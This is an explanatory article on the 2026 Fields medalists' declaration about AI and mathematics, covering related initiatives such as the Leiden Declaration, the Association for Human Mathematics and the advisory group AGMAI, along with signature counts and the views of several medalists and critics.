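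Math and AI is a web page with the text of the declaration and a list of signatures. In the three months since the release, it has had no known officers, members, funding or program, and no known statement or campaign apart from the declaration. People who sign the declaration take on no further duties. Russian news outlets called Math and AI a portal, which is harmless but slightly grand for a single page. Some accounts call it a movement, but that word suggests people who go on acting together, and no such activity has come to light.

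No public account identifies who owns the domain and maintains the list of names. It could be one of the 25, or an assistant or colleague acting for them. Tao's "we" suggests that the medalists consider the site theirs collectively.

The word "movement" better describes the wider protest among mathematicians in 2026, which included several texts and groups with similar names.

| Name | What it is | Date made public | People publicly named |
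|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Statement on AI and mathematics, with recommendations | 2 June | Authors, convener, two website administrators |
| Math and AI | Website with the medalists' declaration and its signatures | 11 September | 25 initial signatories, but no site manager |
| Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) | Organization with members and working groups | 12 September | Members, but no founders |
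| Royal Society Fellows' letter | Letter by mathematicians in the UK's national academy of sciences | 16 September | 42 signers |
| Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) | Group that advises AI companies | 21 September | Nine members |

### The advisory group that followed

AGMAI is the easiest of these to confuse with Math and AI, because the names mean nearly the same thing and the declaration led to the group's creation. Hairer writes that "the original impetus" for it was OpenAI's response to the medalists' text. According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of its future members about an external advisory board. Those members agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited the others. The whole process took ten days at most, since both the group and OpenAI announced it on Monday 21 September.

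The group, the most visible response to the declaration, has nine members. Three are Fields medalists (Gowers, Hairer and Edward Witten), but only Hairer is among the initial signatories. He did not join as a delegate of the 25, and he stresses that the nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians. One of his reasons for joining was the declaration's closing appeal. He writes that it would have been "rather hypocritical" to call on companies to address the problem and then refuse the first chance to talk to one.

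Unlike Math and AI, AGMAI has a stated purpose, named members, a contact address and a host. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton helps with computing, legal questions and communications. The members take no payment, and Hairer says they have signed nothing that restricts what they may say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. They can only advise companies, which are free to ignore them.

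Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of new results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company started training the model behind these results on 28 August, and that the pace of the model's progress surprised even the company's own mathematicians.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

Unlike Math and AI, the AHM is an organization that people join, and it did not grow out of the declaration. Howlett reports that a group of worried mathematicians, including many leading ones, launched it the same week but had been working on it since before the Navier–Stokes news.

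AHM announced its founding in *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026). Proofs and Prompts received the announcement on 11 September, the day of the medalists' release, and published it on 12 September. The byline is "AHM communications group", and the text names no founder. This may be deliberate, since the text describes an organization that mathematicians at all career stages run collectively. Immediately after introducing the AHM, Howlett quotes Naomi Sweeting ("We're trying to build a future that's good for humans"), but identifies her only as a signatory of the declaration, so "we" could mean the association, the signatories or mathematicians in general.

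Membership is free and public, and comes with two commitments. AHM's *Members* sets them out in more detail than the announcement:

- Members do not work with commercial AI companies "by providing technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity."
- Members do not publish mathematical texts that AI models generated. This covers papers, referee reports, lecture notes, teaching materials and books.

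Members who accept an optional third commitment join an "AI-free caucus" and do not prompt AI tools when they look for proofs, explore examples or pose research questions. All members agree to tell their collaborators about their commitments.

The rules have changed slightly since the launch, or at least become more precise. The announcement invited anyone to join, but the membership page limits membership to people in mathematical research at graduate level and above. The first commitment was originally "not to work for AI companies", which sounds like a rule about jobs. The longer version would also rule out appearing in a company's promotional video, as Tao did for OpenAI in May. Read literally, its term "consultation" might even cover the unpaid advice that Hairer and the other AGMAI members give.

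These commitments go much further than the medalists' declaration, which doesn't commit its signers to anything. The medalists accept that AI could enhance mathematical study and direct their criticism at the companies' race. AHM calls AI tools themselves "a fundamental threat to scientific practice and mathematical understanding", and raises environmental and economic objections that the medalists don't. Both groups think the companies' goals conflict with those of mathematicians, and both see mathematics as a test case for other professions. A person could reasonably sign the declaration without joining AHM, and anyone who uses AI to draft papers could not join.

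The association had 808 members in early October, of whom 532 (66 percent) belonged to the AI-free caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, of whom 654 (65 percent) were in the caucus, according to *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026), an article on the small French news site Actu Alt Plus. About a third of the members have made no promise to avoid AI in their research, although the headline translates as "Why 1,008 mathematicians refuse OpenAI's AI".

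Since its launch, the AHM has set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies, which are meant to produce proposals for departments and publishers. Its early website had a Gmail address for contact. By October, the AHM had mailing lists, an FAQ page and a page for public statements.

The first of these, in AHM's *Statements* (2026), dates from 7 October, the day after OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once. The AHM called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI. According to the AHM, AGMAI began its first advice by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. Nobody has issued anything comparable under the name Math and AI.

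### The Leiden Declaration

Tao mentions the Leiden Declaration in both of his posts of 11 September, as a model for collecting signatures and as an example of the kind of consultation that the medalists did not have time to carry out.

According to Leiden University (2026), the idea came out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025 on the mechanization of mathematical research. About sixty people from ten countries took part, including computer scientists and scholars from the humanities and social sciences. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then convened a smaller group to write the text. The Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop, says the group spent eight months on it and received extensive feedback from mathematicians. The medalists spent one week on their declaration.

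The university gives the number of authors as 16, but some reports give 17. The university's page names Portegies as convener in the same sentence as "a working group of 16 participants", so a reader could easily count him twice.

The group published the 11-page declaration only when every member agreed. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who was involved, said in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that the group had debated every point in detail and that the process "tested everyone's patience."

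The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* starts from a list of values. Proofs should give both certainty and an understanding of why something is true. Results should have identifiable authors who take credit and responsibility for them. In principle, anyone should be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards and decide for themselves where research goes.

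The authors then describe how AI threatens each of these values. Current systems can produce arguments that look like proofs but are unreliable. Checking a proof by computer does not entirely remove the problem, because someone still has to confirm that the statement in code means the same as the one in ordinary mathematics. Models that draw on published work often fail to cite it. The authors expect students and early-career mathematicians to suffer most, and they express solidarity with other creative professions. They follow this with recommendations for individuals, institutions, governments and industry.

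The medalists' worries about attribution, students, understanding and other professions had all appeared in the Leiden text three months earlier. This overlap may help explain how 25 people agreed so quickly, though Tao does not say that the medalists worked from that text. The medalists mainly added the argument that companies do harm by using famous problems as benchmarks.

The time spent on consultation also brought institutional support. The IMU opened its May newsletter with an editorial endorsing the declaration (IMU, 2026). The declaration is dated 2 June, so either the IMU knew the text before its release or the newsletter came out late. The medalists had a week to prepare their text, so they could hardly have sought such an endorsement.

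The Leiden website also gives much more information about who is responsible for it. Its *About this website* page names two administrators, Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich and Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. The page lists Portegies as the contact for questions about the text and gives a separate address for reporting problems such as impersonation. Universities and societies cannot use the signing form, and the organizers do not count institutional endorsements as signatures.

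### Later signatures

The medalists' declaration attracted signatures quickly. By 16 September the site listed more than 7,200 people, according to M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich who wrote a critical response for the blog Proofs and Prompts. The blog's editors put the number at "over 7000" when they published his response on 18 September, presumably rounding down the same figure. On 22 September, Hairer wrote that "nearly 8000 mathematicians" had endorsed the text. No later count was found.

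These numbers are rough, but they show that most of the signatures came in the first few days:

7,200 ÷ 5 days = 1,440 a day up to 16 September

(8,000 − 7,200) ÷ 6 days = about 133 a day from 16 to 22 September

The second figure is an upper limit, because the first count was above 7,200 and the second was below 8,000. The pace fell by at least 90 percent. This is unsurprising, because the text had wide press coverage on its first weekend and many of the mathematicians who agreed with it had probably signed by 16 September.

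Neither the medalists nor the journalists who reported on the declaration have publicly described how Math and AI checks signatures. The Leiden organizers have explained their procedure, so it can serve as a comparison.

The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page offers two ways to sign. Researchers can use ORCID, a service that gives each researcher a permanent identification number and a public profile. The site then fills in their affiliation from the profile, if it lists one, and puts a badge linking to the profile next to their name. They can also enter an email address and receive a single-use link that expires after 20 minutes. If the address belongs to a university, the signature gets a "verified email" badge showing the university's domain. Either way, they must accept the terms of participation before their name goes on the public list.

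The badges let readers judge the signatures for themselves. Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* shows 100 names on a page dating from when the total was 4,440. Of these, 74 have an ORCID badge and 18 have a badge for a university email address. The other eight have neither, probably because they signed with a private or company address. They include a professor at the University of Liverpool, so a missing badge doesn't mean that a name is false.

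Even a badge does not establish that a signer is a mathematician. Anyone can register with ORCID, and holders enter much of the information in their profiles themselves. A university email address shows that the signer has an account there, but the signer could be a professor of mathematics, a first-year student or someone in the finance office. The checks do make it tedious to add hundreds of invented names, which is the main risk for an open list.

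Hairer's phrase "nearly 8000 mathematicians" is therefore best read loosely. Nobody has published a breakdown of the signers by occupation, but the Leiden list shows how mixed such a group can be. Its signers include a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a physics student in Regensburg, a professor of environmental and industrial fluid dynamics, and the owner of a company called Mathematical Models. Not all of them would call themselves mathematicians, though they may all know plenty of mathematics.

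Without information about the checks, it is safest to describe the 8,000 as entries on a list. Even if one entry in ten were a duplicate or fake, about 7,200 people would remain, which would still be an impressive total. There is no evidence of errors on that scale.

A larger limitation is that the count cannot show what share of mathematicians agree, because no fixed group was asked to sign and the list has no place for a "no". Gowers and Doğan both explained their objections at length, but the total does not reflect them. Later signers could also see 25 famous names before deciding, and some may have signed mainly because they trusted those people. That is a good reason to sign, but it makes the total weaker evidence for the argument.

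One copy of the Leiden Declaration's signature list, with 4,440 names, dates from some time after 11 September, because a signer's comment on it quotes the medalists' sentence about solving problems being "only a tool and proxy". The signer attributes the sentence to the Leiden Declaration, so even signers could confuse the two texts. The highest total found is 4,487, in another copy of the list. The medalists collected far more names in five days than the Leiden group had in more than three months.

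The totals don't show that mathematicians prefer the medalists' text, which is much shorter, has famous names under it, and came out three days after the biggest news in mathematics for years. Signing it may also have been easier, depending on what the site asks for. The two totals can't be added together, because an unknown number of people signed both. Some comments on the Leiden list respond to the Navier–Stokes news, so the events of September brought signatures to the Leiden declaration too.

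### The Royal Society Fellows' letter

On 16 September, five days after the medalists released their declaration, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society published a separate letter. Unlike the declaration, the letter was closed to people with AI industry collaborations, which excluded Tao, who is also a Fellow.

The medalists announced no such condition. The Fellows' condition protected their letter from the charge that some of its signers had ties to the companies, but it lost them the support of Terence Tao, the mathematician whom journalists most often quote on the subject. The medalists kept Tao's support, but critics could point to his record of promoting AI in mathematics. Doğan found the complaint about the companies' different goals striking, given that prominent mathematicians, "most notably Terence Tao", had spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI. Doğan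 also mentioned that Tao had taken part in an OpenAI event.

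## What signers and non-signers said

Five of the 25 initial signatories (Tao, Smirnov, Hairer, Duminil-Copin and Maynard) are known to have spoken publicly about AI and mathematics around the time of the declaration or in the following months. Of the 22 absent medalists, only Timothy Gowers is known to have explained why he didn't sign. Three others (Jacob Tsimerman, John Pardon and Shing-Tung Yau) have given their views on AI in mathematics.

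These medalists all chose to write something or talk to a journalist, so they may hold stronger views than those who kept quiet. The reasons of the other 20 signers and the other 18 non-signers remain unknown and can't be inferred from these accounts.

### Tao's change of view

Tao probably has the longest public record on AI of any signer. Doğan recalls in the response published by Proofs and Prompts that Quanta Magazine named him "The evangelist for AI in mathematics". In May, Tao appeared in OpenAI's promotional video. On 9 September, the day after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, he discussed the video in a comment on his blog. Howlett reports that he called it "that infamous advertisement" and had mixed feelings about it. Tao wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly, and described companies as "increasingly focused on the race to develop extremely powerful, autonomous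 AI technologies", regardless of the technologies' value to society.

Howlett counts Tao among several leading mathematicians with "a rather sudden change of heart". "Sudden" is a little strong, because Tao had already warned on 3 September, before OpenAI's announcement, that AI solutions could hold a field back. His complaint in the comment is also about the companies' behavior, and he did not take back his view that AI can help mathematicians.

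Tao still held that view in October. In Graeme Green's *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’* (2026), a profile in the British magazine Prospect, he expects that AI could help mathematicians solve open problems faster, but worries that it gives answers without any understanding of where they come from. He says the companies' interests are "not always aligned" with those of the communities that AI should be helping, which is much milder than "severely misaligned". He may have softened his view or just chosen gentler words for an interview about his new book. The profile also says that he became involved with AGMAI, though he was not among the members AGMAI announced in September.

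Tao has disclosed some ties to the AI industry. On 16 September he hosted a guest post by Ben Green, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026). In a note above the post, Tao writes that he supports the letter but has "worked in various collaborations with the AI industry", which prevented him from signing it. He names no companies or sums, but this is still more than the declaration's list gives for any signer.

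The Fellows' letter to Paul Nurse, the president of the Royal Society, is about the possible risk from AI to humanity's existence. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing and should say loudly that this is very worrying. Tao supported the letter, but six weeks later he was not overly anxious about a threat to humanity's existence, according to the Prospect profile. He was more concerned about power grids, banks and the internet, because breaking into a secure server is "quite similar to solving a difficult math problem". He saw a serious risk of a major outage within a year or so.

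### Smirnov, Hairer, Duminil-Copin and Maynard

Stanislav Smirnov gave an interview for China Newsweek's *Is Mathematics Being Destroyed?* (2026) on 12 September, the day after the declaration's release. The interviewer asked why the medalists had drafted and published it in only a few days. Smirnov did not dispute the timing and answered that most of his colleagues had not expected such rapid progress or so much controversy, and that mathematicians now had to move quickly to set the rules for the future. The declaration contains no such rules, so Smirnov presumably saw it as a first step.

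He is less critical of benchmarks than the declaration he signed. He understands why companies measure their models this way, since the models are now so strong that good tests are hard to find. But he objects that the usual result is a very long proof of a famous conjecture, when the ideas people might have had while exploring the conjecture may matter more. He compares mathematics to music and art, and says that many mathematicians value this cultural side most. He adds that phones, aircraft and machine learning rest on mathematics that people first developed for its beauty.

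Two friends had told Smirnov that mathematicians who complain about AI proofs are like ditch diggers who complain about excavators. He replied that the right comparison is to an archaeological dig, where an excavator is also faster but may smash artifacts that a slower team would have preserved.

Smirnov's vase comparison is more concrete than the declaration's "fertile ground" and makes clear what he thinks people stand to lose. But unlike a smashed vase, a solved problem can still be studied, and mathematicians often look for new proofs of known results. The comparison works best if people lose interest in a problem once a machine has solved it. That is plausible for many problems, though nobody has measured it.

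Martin Hairer publicly criticized the companies in the same week that he began advising them. Two days after AGMAI announced its members, the Korean newspaper Edaily reported that he had told a Japanese news organization that companies were using mathematics for publicity. The declaration makes this charge about motives only indirectly, through the word "benchmark".

Hugo Duminil-Copin used the harshest language. OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 6 October, and a week later IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research Field* (2026) reported his warning that such releases could disrupt research, undermine careers and discourage young scholars. He was reacting to an event after the declaration, so his words don't explain why he signed it, but they describe the damage that he and the other medalists had predicted, in his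 own field. One week is too short to tell whether the field has lost its open questions or will soon find new ones, so for now his remarks are evidence of how the release felt to a leading researcher.

James Maynard was already worried about the future of mathematics before the Navier–Stokes dispute. In August he told The Verge, for *The AI takeover of mathematics has begun* (2026), that he had spent much of the past year "soul searching" about it. OpenAI had announced solutions to ten long-standing problems a few days earlier. When the declaration came out, Maynard gave a brief YouTube interview about it, which Tao recommended alongside the text. By November he was Oxford's Regius Professor of Mathematics, and Oxford University's *Professor James Maynard* (2026) covered how mathematicians should respond to AI, among other subjects.

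No statement by June Huh, Shigefumi Mori, Yu Deng, Peter Scholze or Cédric Villani giving personal reasons has come to light. The Korean reports that named Huh quoted only the joint text. Jeong sought comment from other Korean mathematicians, including Sang-il Oum, who leads the discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science. Oum called the declaration very timely and complained that some companies care only about having solved an open problem and neglect the work of understanding the solution. He also feared that people who run a language model on a large batch of problems and publish the few it solves would cut off new shoots and leave mathematics a wasteland.

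Jeong also spoke to Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University and so one of the people the medalists say they are worried for. Kwon said that students need to struggle with exercises and get frustrated, and that a language model makes it very tempting to skip that. Kwon added that a model tends to give students one answer to a question that has several, so they get less practice looking at a problem from different sides.

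### Gowers's reasons for not signing

Timothy Gowers published his explanation on 17 September. Tao put it on his own blog the same day. Gowers starts with a story that supports the declaration. When he was about 11, he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that two positive cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same is true of all higher powers. He decided to start with cubes and looked at the differences between neighboring ones. If any of these differences were itself a cube, the theorem would be false. He then took the differences of the differences, and so on:

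Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125

First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61

Second differences: 12, 18, 24

Third differences: 6, 6

He never proved the theorem, but he discovered that if you start with *n*th powers and keep taking differences, you end up with a row that repeats one number, *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which is 6 for cubes). When teachers covered this years later, he understood it much better than he would have without those hours of play. Gowers tells the story to illustrate a point the medalists stress, that people learn a lot from thinking about a problem even if they fail to solve it.

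He also agrees with them "on the fundamental point that we are facing a crisis", and says he only wants to give a slightly different analysis of it. He does not see himself as part of an opposing camp, and he worries that mathematicians might become "bitterly divided".

Gowers could not accept the declaration's description of solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In his view, mathematicians are spread along a spectrum, which he first described some 25 years ago in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. It runs from people who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to people who mainly want to understand, and use problems as a means to that. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics. He feared that the declaration would amount to telling a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their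 temperament was "wrong".

This is a fair reading of that passage. The medalists rank the two activities by calling one "only a tool" and the other "the primary goal", and they do not qualify the ranking anywhere else. The closest they come is a sentence about mathematicians who use "a wide variety of different approaches, joined by core values". There they allow for different methods but assume that everyone ultimately wants the same thing.

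The objection is weaker against the declaration's main argument, because Gowers is writing about what drives individual mathematicians, while the medalists are mostly writing about what mathematics is for. The two can differ. A doctor may most enjoy the puzzle of a difficult diagnosis, but medicine exists to make people well. Gowers sees this too, since he suspects that most signers care less about what each person understands than about what mathematicians understand collectively.

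The list of signers also suggests that problem solvers found the wording acceptable, since about half of the 25 won their medals at least partly for work on particular problems. Maynard, for example, finds a problem more attractive the harder it is, according to the opening of his Oxford University profile. He and others like him either didn't think the text contradicted their views or didn't mind enough to refuse to sign.

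If Gowers is right about the spectrum, the people at the problem-solving end may have the most to lose, because AI can solve a problem before they do. Someone who mainly wants to understand can at least use the AI's proof as raw material. The medalists don't make this argument, which would be hard to reconcile with their calling solutions a proxy.

Gowers might not have signed even with a few more weeks of consultation and a softer sentence. He calls the passage "perhaps the main reason", so there may be others. He may prefer to speak for himself, since he also responded to the Leiden Declaration with his own blog post, even though that declaration went through a long consultation.

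Gowers anticipated that readers might dismiss him as a friend of the industry. He has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, usually gets access to some of its models a few days before their release, and can use its Pro models for free. OpenAI has never paid him. These ties are small, but free and early access is useful to a researcher. Four days after the post, he also joined AGMAI.

Gowers's own research arguably gives him a reason to resent AI. His Cambridge group works on automatic theorem proving by studying how people find proofs. Language models now prove interesting theorems without that understanding, which has removed one of the main motivations for the group's work. Gowers calls this swallowing the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' term for the finding that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. He still thinks it is worth understanding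 how people find proofs.

### Tsimerman, Pardon and Yau

Gowers mentions that Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 medalist, didn't sign either, and says that his own attitude is very similar to one Tsimerman set out in a post on X. The post shows that the two think alike about problems and understanding, but it doesn't explain why Tsimerman didn't sign. Tsimerman wrote it four months before the declaration, in reply to the mathematician Daniel Litt. X encodes the time of posting in the number in each post's web address, and the number in Gowers's link corresponds to 4 May 2026.

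Peggy Yin (2026) asked John Pardon, another 2026 medalist, where he stood on the declaration in the interview *“The AI understands. 100%”*. He said he would probably have answered completely differently a year earlier. He thinks AI has not yet produced a "real huge conceptual breakthrough", but has produced many proofs that "any human would be very proud to have found themselves".

Before Yin brought up AI in the interview, Pardon had called the division into problem solvers and theory builders "very superficial". Like Gowers, he speaks of a spectrum, but he says that one person can work at several places on it at once, in different projects. He compares a first solution to hacking a path through a forest. If enough people follow, they can eventually build a road, which is the theory that makes the solution easier to understand. The signers describe nearly the same process when they write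 about solutions turning into textbooks. Pardon also thinks people should work things out for themselves even when an AI could explain them, because the pleasure of doing so is "good, fertile ground for coming up with new ideas". The signers also used the image of fertile ground, so Pardon, a medalist who didn't sign, agrees with them on this point.

The remark in the interview's title may not conflict with the declaration, although the case for a conflict is easier to make here. The medalists worry about proofs that no person understands, even if an AI system fully understands them.

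Shing-Tung Yau, who heads a mathematics institute in Shenzhen, is also absent from the list but is much more optimistic about AI. He spoke to Xinhua, China's state news agency, for *Fields Medalist Shing-Tung Yau: China Is in a Golden Age of AI* (2026), published on 26 November. The interview was prompted by Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which consists of about 17 million lines of code and a four-page explanation. Yau said that he would certainly use AI if it could help him discover mathematical truths, and that he would welcome the final proof of a conjecture from a person or a machine. He is not at all worried that AI will replace people. He encourages young people to use it boldly, and says that if it helps them solve a problem, they can wait until afterwards to study and understand the solution.

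He differs most from the medalists on that last piece of advice. They fear that once an answer is known, few people will come back to do the slow work of understanding it, while Yau assumes that people will. The 17 million lines are a good test of whether they do, but that test has barely begun. Yau made his remarks in an article about China's opportunities in AI and did not mention the declaration, so they are not evidence of why he didn't sign it in September.

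### Two responses from outside the list

Proofs and Prompts published responses by two mathematicians without a Fields Medal, who disagree with the medalists for almost opposite reasons. Timothy Nguyen, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote one and had already posted it on X. Doğan wrote the other.

Nguyen predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have often changed their minds about what counts as understanding or as a proof. They moved from geometric constructions to algebra and later to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. Nguyen therefore sees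 computer-checked AI proofs as another tool. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret them, but he thinks this could help by forcing people to decide what is worth understanding.

The medalists are worried about the village too. They write that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them, so both sides agree that somebody has to do this work. They disagree about whether enough people will want to develop a proof they had no part in finding, and Nguyen gives no reason to expect that they will.

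Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, once a great scientific challenge with large rewards. Satellite navigation now gives anyone their position without any skill, and nobody misses the old methods. But sailors only wanted to know where they were. If Tao is right about Navier–Stokes, the bare answer was never what people most needed from that problem. The comparison works better for the many theorems that people mainly want to use.

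Nguyen's last argument is that if some celebrated problems turn out to be fairly easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery about the problems. This argument is harder to answer, and the medalists do not discuss this possibility.

Doğan agrees with much of the declaration but was "completely dissatisfied" with it, mostly because of what it leaves out. Doğan answers "Well, of course" to the claim that companies and mathematicians have different goals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are corporations with commercial aims, and Doğan thinks mathematicians look naive when they complain about this. The reply is a little hasty, since the medalists also say how the difference does harm. But they never explain why a company would change course at their request.

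Doğan's stronger criticism is of mathematicians themselves. Universities count papers and citations, hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists, and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to reward output for decades "and then blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". If the number of proved statements is a poor measure of value, it was already a poor one before AI. He thinks the twenty-five Fields medalists wasted a chance to use their standing to call for different rewards.

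This applies directly to the medalists, because the Fields Medal is part of the reward system and they have benefited from that system more than almost anyone. Nguyen makes the related remark that AI upsets a culture that gives prizes and prestige to whoever solves a difficult problem first. The medalists wrote only that their profession would "need to adapt". The Association for Human Mathematics, which has working groups on hiring and journals, is closer to what Doğan wanted.

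Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but make no comparable progress in the rest of mathematics. If future systems can also explain proofs well, AI could narrow the gap between solving and understanding that the medalists describe. The declaration allows for this when it says that AI could enhance understanding, but the medalists don't say how likely this is.

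No signer is known to have replied publicly to Gowers, Nguyen or Doğan. Tao gave Gowers's criticism space on his blog, and Hairer serves with Gowers on AGMAI, so there is little sign so far of the bitter division Gowers feared, at least among the medalists.

### Responses from AI companies

No AI company is known to have published a point-by-point answer to the declaration. OpenAI responded mainly by approaching mathematicians, which led to AGMAI. This met the medalists' request that companies address the issues, but it did not commit OpenAI to stop using famous problems as benchmarks. China Newsweek reported in its introduction to the Smirnov interview that OpenAI had already turned to the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, and did not plan to claim the prize money for Navier–Stokes.

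OpenAI was also responding to other criticism in those weeks. Hong ended an article about the declaration with OpenAI's denial that it had accessed Buckmaster's research, but that denial answered an accusation by Buckmaster, which the medalists had not made. On 10 September, the day before the declaration came out, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after researchers there criticized the company, according to Dmytro Sizov's *OpenAI's Feud With Mathematicians Escalates* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

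IBTimes UK reported that by mid-October OpenAI was also paying for efforts to verify the manuscripts it had released. This helps with the practical problem of checking whether hundreds of proofs are correct, but the medalists' complaint applies to correct proofs too.

The medalists addressed AI companies in general, which includes Anthropic and Google. Neither company is known to have replied. Nguyen works for Google DeepMind, but he first posted his response on his own X account, and nothing in it suggests he was speaking for the company.
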